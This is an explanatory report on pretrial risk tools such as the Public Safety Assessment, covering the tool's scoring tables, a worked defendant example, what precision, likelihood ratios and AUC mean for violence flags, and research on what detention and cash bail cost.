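# Algorithmic risk assessment in bail decisions: detention, cash bail, the cost of a flag and fairness

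## How courts decide on release, and what the risk tools compute

Bail allows a person accused of a crime to wait for trial at home instead of in jail. In the United States, a judge usually decides on bail within days of the arrest, while the law still presumes the accused innocent. A person who is released may skip court or commit a new crime, but one kept in jail may lose a job or home, even if they would have come to every hearing and hurt nobody.

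Dozens of American jurisdictions now give judges a score from a risk tool to help them decide on release. A risk tool is a published point system or statistical model that estimates what an arrested person would do if released before trial. One prominent tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), turns a criminal record into scores. A local table turns those scores into a recommendation, which the judge can follow or ignore.

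### The first appearance

In Dane County, Wisconsin, the accused comes before a judicial officer called a commissioner about 48 hours after arrest, in a courtroom attached to the jail. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, observed these hearings while running a randomized trial of the PSA there. Each case took three to seven minutes, and an afternoon's list had 20 to 40 people. The commissioner had the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The prosecutor talked about the charges and the person's record, and the public defender talked about the person's job, family and years in the county. The accused usually said nothing.

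In four Utah counties, judges decide on bail without a hearing. According to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the judge reads the file on a screen, with no lawyer speaking for either side, and decides in one sitting whether the police had grounds for the arrest and what to do about bail.

Judges usually consider the risk that the accused will miss court and the risk that the accused will commit a new crime. State laws differ on how to weigh these risks. Arizona and Iowa have judges consider both, while New York's bail statute focuses on appearance in court, as Imai, Jiang and colleagues note in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Wisconsin combines the two approaches by letting the commissioner consider the seriousness of the charge and the person's record, but set bail only as high as needed to bring the person back to court.

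A judge can choose from up to three kinds of order. The mildest is release without money, on a promise to return. Utah calls this release on own recognizance. Wisconsin uses a signature bond, under which the accused owes a set sum if they break the terms, but Dane County rarely collects it, so in practice the bond works like a promise. The next is cash bail, which requires the accused to deposit a sum with the court before leaving jail. The harshest is remand, which keeps the person in jail with no option to pay for release. Utah judges occasionally use remand. In Wisconsin the procedure is so burdensome that Greiner and colleagues found no record of anyone in Dane County attempting it, and the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Pretrial Subcommittee Initiatives* page describes every defendant as entitled to a bail amount that would secure their release if paid.

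Cash bail in Wisconsin can therefore be a condition of release or a way to keep someone in jail, and the paperwork looks the same for both. One person with a $500 order pays it the same afternoon and goes home. Another doesn't have $500 and stays in jail, possibly until the case ends. Wisconsin also bans commercial bail bonds, so a defendant can't pay a bondsman a fee to put up the money. A commissioner who wants to keep somebody in jail can set a high figure, knowing that the person will probably be unable to pay. This report does not treat a cash bail order as detention, though it often leads to detention, and a study's count of cash bail orders is not a count of people in jail.

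Even when a judge requires no money, the accused may stay in jail because of another case, an immigration hold or a medical evaluation. Bail orders can also change. In Wisconsin, the accused can ask for a bail review as often as every 72 hours, although in practice this happens once, or at most two or three times, in a case.

Courts in Dane County usually release defendants without requiring cash bail. Of the 1,891 first arrests that Imai and colleagues analysed from the trial, the commissioner ordered a signature bond in 1,410, cash bail of up to $1,000 in 262, and higher cash bail in 219.

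### What the tools predict

The PSA scores three outcomes separately: a missed court date, new criminal activity and new violent criminal activity. A missed court date counts if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. New criminal activity means that the police arrest or cite the person again before the case is over, and new violent criminal activity means that they do so for a violent offence. In Dane County and Utah, researchers counted only offences that can carry jail time.

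These are all entries in official records, which can differ from what people actually did. A burglary that the police never solve does not appear in the data, and an arrest of the wrong person counts as new criminal activity. If a defendant misses a hearing because he missed the bus, and the judge simply sets a new date, the tool does not count it as a missed court date. Whether an offense counts as violent depends on a list of statutes. Jason Hanson, the commissioner who heard most of the cases in the Dane County trial, complained to Greiner and colleagues that the list included statutes with words like "shove" or "strike" but, as he understood it, left out firing a gun into a building.

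How useful a score can be depends on how common the outcomes are. Over a twelve-month follow-up, 29.5 per cent of the 1,891 people missed a court date, and police arrested or cited 27.7 per cent for a new offence and 5.8 per cent for a violent one.

### The nine factors and their points

Experiments with guidelines for bail decisions go back to the Manhattan Bail Project of the early 1960s. Modern tools replace the guidelines with statistics from past cases. Researchers funded by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, finished building one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in 2013.

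They wanted a tool that needed no interview with the accused. A clerk can look up all nine factors: age, the current charge, and seven facts about the person's history with the courts. Race, sex and address are not included, but leaving out race does not settle whether a score is fair, as the long dispute over another tool, COMPAS, showed. The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a short explainer by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which helps counties use the tool. A dash means the factor is not used in that score.

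| Factor | Missed court date | New criminal activity | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 for any conviction | 1 | 1 for any conviction |
| Prior felony conviction | (same point) | 1 | (same point) |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
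| Missed court date in past two years | 2 (4 if two or more) | 1 (2 if two or more) | – |
| Missed court date before that | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| **Most points possible** | **7** | **13** | **7** |

The clerk's software adds up each column and converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk.

| Score | Points, missed court date | Points, new criminal activity |
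|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3–4 |
| 4 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| 5 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
| 6 | 7 | 9–13 |

The third total determines whether the printout shows a violence flag. The flag appears only at four points or more, so the judge can't tell from it whether an unflagged person has three points or none.

The last step is the release matrix, the local table that turns scores into a recommendation. Dane County's had four levels, from a signature bond up to cash bail with the strictest conditions. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) simplifies these to two, signature bond and cash bail. Its rule recommends cash bail if either six-level score is 5 or 6, if the violence flag is present, or if the case involves certain serious violent charges or extradition from another state. Otherwise, it recommends a signature bond.

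### One defendant from start to finish

Daniel, an invented defendant, is 22. The police arrest him after a fight outside a bar, and the charge is battery, which his county lists as violent. He already has a shoplifting charge pending. He has one earlier misdemeanor conviction, for which he paid a fine, and no felony or violent convictions. He missed a court date eight months ago.

For the missed-court score, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the recent missed court date. These 4 points convert to a score of 4.

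For new criminal activity he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor and 1 for the missed court date. These 7 points convert to a score of 5.

He gets 2 points toward the violence flag for the battery charge, 1 for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction. Four points trigger the flag.

Daniel has a score of 5 and a flag, and either is enough for the matrix to recommend cash bail. The shoplifting charge is nonviolent and no court has tested it. Without that charge, and with everything else unchanged, his missed-court points would drop to 3, which is still a score of 4. His points for new criminal activity would drop to 4, a score of 3. His violence points would drop to 3, and the flag would disappear. The matrix would then recommend a signature bond.

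If the fight had happened after Daniel's 23rd birthday, his score for new criminal activity would have been 4 instead of 5, but the flag would still have led to a recommendation of cash bail. The flag depends on the charge being battery. Hearings in Dane County went ahead even if the prosecutor had not filed charges, in which case the court used the charges the police had proposed. If the prosecutor later charged Daniel with disorderly conduct instead, he would lose two violence points and the flag, but the commissioner would already have made the decision.

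The commissioner, the prosecutor and the public defender usually got the printout only minutes before the hearing. Hanson told Greiner and colleagues that he first read the missed-court score and the missed dates behind it, then checked for a pending case, then looked at the score for new criminal activity. He gave the violence flag little weight because he found a yes or no too coarse. So in Hanson's courtroom, Daniel's pending charge might have counted for more than his flag.

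### What the data settle and what people choose

The points come mainly from data. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment*, the developers drew on 750,000 cases from around the country and checked the result on another 500,000. A factor earns more points the more closely it is associated with the outcome. The developers also had to make design choices, and Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020) criticise several of them in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*. They object to the whole-number points, to the sudden drop at age 23, because risk doesn't change overnight, and to adding up points, because this ignores how factors combine. The last objection is slightly too strong, since the tool includes one such combination, the extra violence point for people of 20 or younger. The simple scoring does let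 a defence lawyer check the sum in a minute, as with Daniel. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much accuracy the rounding loses, because the developers have published the points but, as Faddoul and colleagues complain, neither the statistical model nor the data behind them.

Choosing a cut-off for the flag depends on how bad it is to warn a judge about a harmless person compared with giving no warning about a dangerous one. Data can show how often people with three, four or five violence points are later arrested for violence, but two people who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about where to set the cut-off. Lowering it from four points to three would flag some more people who would be violent and also more who would not, including the version of Daniel without a shoplifting charge. Even at four points the flag is a weak signal, since most of the people it marks are not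 later arrested for violence.

Counties may not change this cut-off. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), they may not alter the factors, points or scaling, merge the three results into one, or calculate scores by hand.

The matrix, by contrast, is local policy. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and others together choose a release level for every box in the grid. When they first do this, they do not know how people with each score behave in their own county. They know that a score of 1 went with a success rate of roughly 90 per cent where the PSA was developed, and they have to guess the local rates from there.

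Dane County's cutoff at 5 reflected two judgements, that the risk at that score is high enough to act on and that the right response is to ask for money. The PSA's supporters now reject the second. Their current rules keep detention and money out of the matrix, and in June 2021 Alsdorf and Ireland's *Best Practices in Pretrial* advised Dane County officials to replace the old table. The Dane County trial, which ran from 2017 to 2019, therefore tested a kind of matrix that the tool's supporters no longer recommend. Other counties attach different advice to similar scores. In Utah, Davis County's *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* ties PSA scores to check-ins and court reminders, with extra reminders at the top levels. A matrix from Mesa County, Colorado, which the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance offers as an example, includes detention as an option when both the risk and the charge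 are serious.

Under the PSA, a 40-year-old with no record who is accused of murder gets 0 points, 0 points and 2 points, which means the lowest possible score on both scales and no flag. Few judges would grant a signature bond on that basis, so many counties, including Dane County, add overrides for certain types of charge. Faddoul and colleagues think this defeats the purpose of a tool meant to correct intuition with evidence. The overrides have some justification, though, because the PSA estimates how likely a new arrest is, and a county may reasonably also care how serious the new crime could be. An override made for that reason is a judgement about harm, but a judge who sees it on the same printout as the scores could easily mistake it for a statistical finding.

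### Two "what if" outcomes

A risk score for Daniel concerns what happens if he goes home. A commissioner needs to know something more, namely what difference cash bail would make. Researchers express this with two outcomes for each person, only one of which will ever come about:

- **Y(0)**, rearrest if released: 1 if the police would arrest Daniel again after a release without money, and 0 if they would not.
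- **Y(1)**, rearrest if cash bail is set: 1 if they would arrest him again after a cash bail order, and 0 if they would not.

The same pair can describe missed court dates or violent arrests. Y(1) is the outcome after a cash bail order, whether Daniel stays in jail or his mother pays that evening and he is back at the bar by the weekend. Cash bail might lower the chance of a rearrest, because he stays in jail or because he wants the money back. It might raise the chance if trying to find the money leaves him desperate, or if he loses his job after a month in jail. When Y(0) and Y(1) are equal, the order has no effect on rearrest, however high his score.

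This is Imai, Shin and colleagues' main criticism of risk scores. A high score gives information about Y(0) and none about Y(1), yet people tend to read it as advice to step in. The PSA matches even Y(0) only roughly, because its outcomes cover anyone on pretrial release, including people who paid to get out.

A further problem with Y(0), called the selective labels problem, is that what a person would have done if released can be observed only for people who were released. Suppose a commissioner sees 100 people, gives 80 of them signature bonds and sets cash bail for 20. In the following months the police rearrest 16 of the 80, or 20 per cent. Nobody knows Y(0) for the other 20. The court's records are consistent with a rearrest rate for all 100 on signature bonds anywhere from 16 per cent, if none of the 20 would have been rearrested, to 36 per cent, if all of them would have been.

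The gap can also mislead whoever builds a tool. Suppose ten of the 100 had threatened a witness, and the commissioner released only the two whose families had already taken them to live in another city. The police rearrest neither. In the data on released people, threatening a witness then appears to carry no risk. Because the commissioner rightly detained the other eight, the data lack the cases that would have shown the risk, and a tool trained on these data would give threats no points.

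In Dane County, the police arrested or cited 29 per cent of people for something new after a signature bond (413 of 1,410) and 23 per cent after a cash bail order (110 of 481). Cash bail may have prevented some crime, but the gap is hard to interpret. Some of the 481 spent part of the period in jail, where they had fewer chances to be rearrested, and the commissioner had chosen them for cash bail because they seemed different from the rest. If they were riskier to begin with, the raw gap understates what the orders prevented. The experiment does not solve this problem, because it randomised only whether the commissioner saw the PSA printout, and the commissioner still chose who got cash bail. The rates of violent arrest were almost the same, at 5.7 per cent after a signature bond and 6.0 per cent after cash bail, and are no easier to interpret.

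## What a high-risk flag tells a judge

Suppose a county's judges release 1,000 people, and the police later rearrest 30 of them for violence. A risk tool had flagged 40 per cent of those 30 and 10 per cent of the other 970.

| | Rearrested for violence | Not rearrested for violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 97 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 873 | 891 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

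The base rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3 per cent. A judge considering a flagged person's case needs to know the precision, which is the share of flags that are right. Here it is 12 out of 109, or 11 per cent.

The false positive rate has a different denominator, the 970 people whom the police did not rearrest for violence. The tool flagged 97 of them, so the rate is 10 per cent, even though 89 per cent of the people it flagged were not rearrested for violence. Faddoul and colleagues confuse the two measures when they report a "false positive rate" of 97 per cent for violence among high scorers on the PSA in Kentucky. Their figure is the share of high scorers with no violent rearrest, which is one minus precision.

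The tool flags 40 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other, so the likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 10, or 4.

Most studies of risk tools instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a tool ranks people. It is the chance that the tool rates a person picked at random from the 30 as riskier than one picked at random from the 970, with ties counted as half. A coin toss would score 0.5. In the example, the tool ranks the pair correctly 36 per cent of the time and ties 58 per cent of the time, so its AUC is 0.65. That is an ordinary result. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, cites AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. The AUC does not change with the base rate. If 300 of the 1,000 were violent instead of 30, the AUC would still be 0.65, but precision would rise to 63 per cent.

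Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is even less useful. The tool is correct for 885 of the 1,000 people, while a tool that never flagged anybody would be correct for 970.

A tool is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the outcome occurs. The tool would be well calibrated if it put the risk at 11 per cent for flagged people and 2 per cent for everyone else, and badly calibrated if it put the risk for flagged people at 30 per cent, although it would flag the same 109 people. The PSA prints no probabilities, so we can only look at what happened to people with each score, and this varies by place. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) reports that police in Portland, Oregon, rearrested 32 per cent of people with the top score for new criminal activity. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) puts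 the figure at about 40 per cent in two New Mexico court districts. In New Jersey, 53 per cent faced a new charge. The studies define a new offence differently, which explains some of the gap, but a judge can't assume that a score of 6 means the same risk everywhere.

### How strong a flag would have to be

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, worked out how high the likelihood ratio must be for a violence flag to be right at least half the time. The derivation takes a few lines. Let π be the base rate, s the share of true cases that the tool flags, and q the false positive rate. Flagged true cases make up sπ of everyone, and flagged people who are not true cases make up q(1 − π). Bayes' rule then gives

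precision = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)).

The odds that a flag is right are the first quantity divided by the second:

odds that a flag is right = (s / q) × π / (1 − π).

Here s/q is the likelihood ratio and π/(1 − π) is the odds before seeing the flag. In the example, the odds after seeing it are 4 × 30/970, or 12 to 97, as in the table.

For a flag to be right at least half the time, the odds that it is right must be at least 1, so the likelihood ratio must be at least (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate. This minimum is 970/30, or about 32, at a 3 per cent base rate, 19 at 5 per cent and 99 at 1 per cent. For a target precision α, the ratio must be at least α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π, so even for a flag to be right a quarter of the time at a 3 per cent base rate, the ratio must be nearly 11. To reach a ratio of 32 and still catch 12 of the 30, the tool in the example could wrongly flag only 12 people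 instead of 97.

None of this is controversial. Epidemiologists have long used the same formula for screening tests, as Pollanen acknowledges, and it applies equally to a judge's hunch. But the claim that current tools have likelihood ratios of roughly 2 to 6 needs checking.

### The evidence for "2 to 6"

Pollanen gives only one directly measured likelihood ratio, from COMPAS scores for 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS labelled as "high risk" 39.6 per cent of those who went on to commit violent offences and 9.2 per cent of the rest, a ratio of 4.3, with a margin of error from 3.1 to 5.8. The other support is indirect. Reviews put the typical AUC for violence near 0.7, which usually corresponds to a likelihood ratio below 5. For the PSA, Pollanen cites only AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66 from Kentucky.

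Recent validation studies allow a direct check, because the likelihood ratio can be calculated from the number of people flagged and the rearrest rates of flagged and unflagged people. The table also includes an older study from Harris County, Texas, as summarised in *PSA Research*, a digest by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR). That summary doesn't give the number of people flagged, so its rates give only an upper limit on the ratio.

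| Place | Cases | Violent rearrest if flagged | Violent rearrest if not flagged | Likelihood ratio of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two New Mexico districts | 10,872 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 2.4 |
| Portland, Oregon | 7,077 | 10.1% | 5.8% | 1.7 |
| Harris County, Texas | over 60,000 | 10.2% | 3.6% | 3 at most |

So the PSA's violence flag has a ratio at or below the bottom of the 2 to 6 range. It caught only about 11 per cent of the people police later rearrested for violence in Portland, and about 28 per cent in New Mexico. The base rate in both places was about 6 per cent, twice the 3 per cent in the example, partly because Pollanen counts only violent felonies while Portland also counts misdemeanour domestic assault. At 6 per cent, a flag needs a ratio of about 16 to be right half the time, and neither flag comes close.

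Some of the weakness comes from reducing the violence points to a yes or no. The flag's AUC was 0.58 in New Mexico and 0.52 in Portland. In Georgia and Washington state, studies that kept the points as a graded scale found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66. The comparison across places is rough, but it supports the Dane County commissioner's complaint that the flag was too coarse. Portland's court officials had already decided not to show the flag to judges, and Lovins and Magnuson advised them to keep withholding it.

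The PSA's two six-level scores do better, though not everywhere. The AUC for new criminal activity was 0.68 in New Mexico and 0.66 in Portland, and for missed court dates it was 0.71 in New Mexico and 0.63 in Portland. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) rated the missed-court score poor and the score for new criminal activity fair. The researchers couldn't test the violence flag because the county had not recorded violent rearrests consistently, and they had to leave out 2,956 cash bail cases because the records didn't show who had paid and been released.

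The digest calls an AUC of 0.65 in Fulton County, Georgia, "good", but it would be "fair" by the benchmarks that Severson and colleagues use. Both ratings compare a tool with other criminal justice tools, so a "good" AUC does not mean that the tool is good enough for deciding whom to jail.

### Why rescaling the scores doesn't help

The usual remedy for a tool that overstates risk is recalibration, which means adjusting the stated probabilities to match what happened. Suppose the county in the example had been telling judges that people with four or more violence points have a 30 per cent risk, then checked its records and corrected the figure to 11 per cent. The same 109 people would still have four or more points, and the same 12 of them would still be the true cases.

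Pollanen proves this in general. If a rescaling keeps everyone in the same order, the people above any cut-off on the old scale are exactly the people above the matching cut-off on the new one, so s, q and their ratio stay the same. Some recalibration methods merge neighbouring scores, which can remove possible cut-offs but can't produce a better one. The proof covers only a single rescaling applied to everybody, since rescaling men's and women's scores separately can change who ranks above whom.

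Recalibration can still improve decisions, since a judge might detain someone at an estimated risk of 30 per cent but release the same person at 11 per cent. Unlike recalibration, raising the cut-off changes who gets a flag and may increase the likelihood ratio. But Pollanen argues that with AUCs like the PSA's and a 3 per cent base rate, a cut-off high enough to make flags right half the time would flag very few people and miss most of the violent ones.

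### The number needed to detain

Doctors describe a treatment by the number of patients they must treat to help one. Pollanen adapts this into a "number needed to detain", the number of flagged people a court must jail to prevent one violent offence. It is one divided by precision, which in the example is 109/12, or about nine. Pollanen would print this figure on risk reports, with a note that the flag is right about one time in nine. That is roughly accurate for the PSA, whose flag was right one time in eight in New Mexico and one in ten in Portland, because higher base rates made up for weaker flags.

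The formula assumes that detention prevents every offence the flag correctly predicts, which is true only if the court keeps people in jail until their cases end. If the court holds the 109 for half that time, and the 12 offences would have been spread evenly over the whole period, detention prevents six offences and the number needed to detain is 18. The number of cash bail orders per prevented crime would be higher still, because some people pay and are released. The formula also ignores any later crimes that time in jail makes more likely. On the other hand, it counts only violent crimes that led to rearrest, so detention may prevent more crime than the formula shows.

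A flag that is wrong nine times in ten can still carry information. Preventing one violent offence would take about 33 detentions if people were jailed at random from the 1,000, about 50 if only unflagged people were jailed, and nine if only flagged people were. Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?*, made a similar comparison using records of over 15,000 people charged with felonies and released in Albuquerque's county. They found that detaining everyone charged with a violent felony, as some legislators wanted, would be little more accurate than detaining released defendants at random, and would jail 20 or more people for each violent felony prevented. Among people with both the top PSA score and the violence flag, 7 per cent faced a new violent felony charge, so detaining them would mean jailing about 14 people for each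 such charge. That is more accurate than the proposed law, but 71 per cent of the people in that group faced no new charge of any kind.

Whether 9 or 14 is too many depends on how much harm jail does and how much risk justifies it. A warning that is right one time in nine may be enough to justify extra court reminders but not jail. Pollanen's criticism concerns detention and doesn't rule out using predictions for milder measures.

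### The people nobody released

All these figures come only from released people, and the base rate among everyone arrested may be higher. Pollanen calls this selective labels problem the strongest objection to the argument and gives three answers.

A judge needs to know the risk if the person goes home, which is what the records of released people estimate. Pollanen says a higher true base rate would make the analysis "more conservative", but this gets the direction wrong. A higher base rate lowers the likelihood ratio a flag needs, so the real requirement would be easier to meet than the paper's figure.

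Pollanen cites a 2018 study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, in which releasing people whom some judges would detain and others would not raised violent crime by about half a percentage point. The study provides little evidence about people whom nearly every judge detains, but doubling the base rate from 3 to 6 per cent leaves plenty of room for error. Even at 6 per cent, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 16 to make violent crime as likely as not.

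The last answer is that if the people in jail are far more dangerous than those released, judges are already finding them without the tool, and if they aren't, the low base rate still applies. This answer is less convincing because judges who see the scores may be finding dangerous people partly with the tool's help.

Missing outcomes can also distort the likelihood ratio. Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen (2020), in *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL*, explain that if a tool works and judges use it well, they detain the riskiest of the flagged people, which makes the tool look worse than it is. Suppose the judges in the example had also detained 50 flagged people, 20 of whom would have been violent if released. Including them would raise the likelihood ratio from 4 to 5 and precision from 11 to 20 per cent, but the flag would still be wrong four times in five.

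### Violent rearrest and any rearrest

A flag is right much more often when a tool predicts any rearrest, because rearrest in general is far more common than rearrest for violence. In Fulton County, 24 per cent of released people were rearrested for something and 7 per cent for violence, according to APPR. In Pierce County, Washington, the figures were 29 and 8 per cent. At a base rate of 25 per cent, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of only 3 to be right half the time.

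In the New Mexico study, a top score for new criminal activity had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, only slightly higher than the violence flag's 2.4. Yet 40 per cent of people with the top score were rearrested, while 13 per cent of people with the violence flag were rearrested for violence. Nearly all of this difference comes from the base rates, because rearrest for any offence is more common than rearrest for violence.

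"Any rearrest" covers very different events. *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026) points out that many studies count serious felonies and petty misdemeanours together. Among the more than 15,000 felony defendants in the Albuquerque data, only 15 were charged with a new first-degree felony, the most serious kind, according to NM Political Report's *New study shows small amount of defendants charged with second crime*. At a rate of one in a thousand, a flag for that outcome would need a likelihood ratio of 999 to be right half the time. A judge who reads a high score for new criminal activity as a warning of violence will be badly misled. In the Kentucky data, 26 per cent of people with the top score were rearrested for any offence, and 4 per cent for a violent one.

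## What detention and cash bail cost, and what they prevent

The number needed to detain is based on the assumption that jail prevents the crimes a flag correctly predicts, and it leaves out how jail affects the people held there. Comparing people jailed before trial with people released can't reliably measure either effect, because the people judges choose to hold may already differ from those they release.

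Detaining people at random would show what detention does, but it would be unjust. Some large cities already assign defendants to judges at random, though, and those judges differ a great deal in how often they detain people.

### The luck of the judge

Philadelphia's bail court is open 24 hours a day. Magistrates work rotating shifts, and people arrested anywhere in the city appear by video before whoever is on duty, as Gupta, Hansman and Frenchman describe in *The Heavy Costs of High Bail* (2016). Some magistrates are much stricter than others.

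Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 1,000 defendants, and the two groups are alike because the court schedule determined which judge each defendant saw. The strict judge detains 500 people and the lenient judge detains 300. Courts later convict 530 of the strict judge's defendants and 500 of the lenient judge's. The strict judge's group had 200 more detentions and 30 more convictions, so detention raised the chance of conviction by 15 percentage points (30/200) for those 200 people.

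These 200 are the borderline cases, whom one judge would hold and the other would release. Nobody can identify them individually, because each defendant sees only one of the judges, and the method gives only an average for the group. The method also needs many cases. With 100 defendants per judge, the same pattern would be a gap of three convictions, which could easily be chance.

Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The US Pretrial System*, list three other conditions for measuring the effects of detention by comparing strict and lenient judges. The judges must differ in how often they detain people. A judge must affect later outcomes only by detaining or releasing people, which is easier to believe in Philadelphia because the magistrate who sets bail has no part in the trial. And the lenient judge must release anyone the strict judge would. A judge who is hard on drug charges and easy on assaults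 would break this last condition.

The second condition may not hold, because a strict judge probably also sets cash bail for more of the people who manage to pay it and go home. If paying hurts them, for instance because they fall behind on rent, the estimated effect of detention includes that harm.

### What detention did to borderline defendants

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang's 2018 study, which Pollanen used for the base rate, is the most thorough application of the method. It covers over 400,000 people arrested in Philadelphia and Miami between 2007 and 2014 and links their court files to federal tax records. The table gives the effects of detention on borderline defendants, as Dobbie and Yang report them.

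| Outcome | Change caused by detention, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Found guilty | +14.0 |
| Missed court date | −15.6 |
| Rearrest before the case ends | −18.9 |
| Rearrest after the case ends | +12.1 |
| In a formal job three to four years after the bail hearing | −9.4 |

Ouss and Stevenson note in *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?* (2022) that researchers in this field usually count anyone who spends at least three nights in jail as detained. The figures therefore average over people who got out in the first week and people who waited months.

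Most of the extra convictions were guilty pleas. A prosecutor can offer a detained person a sentence of "time served", meaning the days already spent in jail. Someone who accepts goes home at once, but with a criminal record. Someone who insists on a trial may wait a long time. In Gupta and colleagues' data, the median time from the bail hearing to trial was 200 days. This fits Dobbie, Goldin and Yang's finding that detention had little or no effect on whether people were behind bars after their case ended.

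The method can't show how many of these extra convictions were wrongful. Some innocent people must have pleaded guilty to get out, but some guilty people would have escaped conviction if they had been free to prepare a defence or wait for a witness to lose interest. Either way, the verdict depended partly on which magistrate was on duty. Dobbie and Yang report that one in five detained felony defendants in large counties is later acquitted or has the charges dismissed.

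Employment among detained defendants fell by a quarter compared with released defendants, which Dobbie, Goldin and Yang attribute to the stigma of a conviction. Detained defendants had little formal income to lose: only 32 per cent had a formal job in the year before arrest, and their average formal income was $4,524. Tax records miss work paid in cash, so part of the measured loss may be a move into informal work, such as odd jobs for neighbours.

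Detention prevented many rearrests while the case was open but added others afterwards, perhaps because people who had lost their jobs had less reason to stay out of trouble. Subtracting one rearrest figure from the other doesn't give the net effect, because a person arrested in both periods counts in both. Over the whole period, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found no net effect on new crime. The rearrest figures also cover arrests of every kind. The half-point rise in violent crime that Pollanen took from the same study is far smaller.

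Leslie and Pope (2017) found much the same pattern in New York City. In *The Unintended Impact of Pretrial Detention on Case Outcomes*, they applied the judge method to nearly a million cases and found that detention raised felony defendants' chance of conviction by 13 percentage points. Detention also reduced rearrests while cases were open, but an increase in rearrests within two years of the case ending offset most of that reduction. In Philadelphia, Stevenson (2016) found that detention made conviction 13 per cent more likely, added almost five months to sentences, and left people owing hundreds or thousands of dollars in court fees.

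### Misdemeanours in Harris County

More than half of the people accused of misdemeanours in Harris County, Texas, waited for their case in jail, according to *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2016). The study covers over 380,000 cases from 2008 to 2013, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Findings from Harris County* (2017).

For their main results, Heaton and colleagues compared detained and released people who matched on 121 categories of charge, criminal history, age, race, neighbourhood, bail amount and other recorded facts, rather than using the judge method. Detained people were 14 percentage points more likely to be convicted and 17 points more likely to get a jail sentence. Their sentences averaged nine days longer, more than double those of similar people who were released. By eighteen months after the bail hearing,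 detention was associated with 30 per cent more new felonies and 20 per cent more new misdemeanours.

Matching can only account for recorded differences between defendants. Heaton and colleagues found that cruder matching, of the kind earlier researchers had used, made detention look more harmful than their own detailed matching did, so unrecorded differences could still be inflating their figures. For example, relatives who won't pay $500 may have lost patience with the defendant for reasons that also predict another arrest. As a check, the researchers used the fact that bail money is easier to get at some times than at others, so the timing of an arrest affects who stays in jail. This gave very similar results.

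Detention looks worse on these crime figures than on those from Philadelphia, Miami and New York, where its effects on crime before and after trial roughly cancelled out. A plausible reason is that misdemeanour cases end quickly, so detention has little time to prevent crime, while even a few days or weeks in jail can be long enough for someone to lose a job.

### A price per detention

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang also estimate that detaining a typical borderline defendant costs society between $55,143 and $99,124 more than it saves. The estimate includes the cost of running the jail, finding people who miss court, crime before and after trial, and defendants' lost earnings. The net cost is highest for people with no recent criminal history, who have the most to lose from a first conviction.

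Dobbie and Yang call the calculation behind these figures rough. It leaves out any crime that the prospect of jail deters among people who have not been arrested, which would count in favour of detention. It also leaves out harm to children and other relatives, and the loss of liberty itself, which researchers have tried to value by asking people to compare a stay in jail with being the victim of a crime. The omitted harms and benefits could be large, and nobody knows their net size. Still, for current practice to break even, deterrence would have to be worth at least $55,000 per borderline detention, even with the loss of liberty valued at zero.

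Running jails is only a small part of the cost of detention, though it is the part that appears in a county's budget. Local governments spend about $25 billion a year running jails, and 70 per cent of the inmates have not been convicted, according to Albright (2025).

### The two effects of cash bail

Cash bail gives people who pay it an incentive to return to court, and it jails people who don't pay. These two effects need separate evidence, because a county could keep one without the other.

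Many defendants who are given money bail don't pay it and stay in jail. In the 75 largest counties in 2009, judges set money bail for 72 per cent of felony defendants, and nearly half of those people stayed in jail, according to Dobbie and Yang. Even when bail was $500 or less, 46 per cent of misdemeanour defendants in New York City in 2013 remained in jail until their case ended, Heaton and colleagues report. Some of them stayed for reasons other than poverty, such as another case that would have kept them in jail anyway, or an expected jail sentence that they wanted to start serving.

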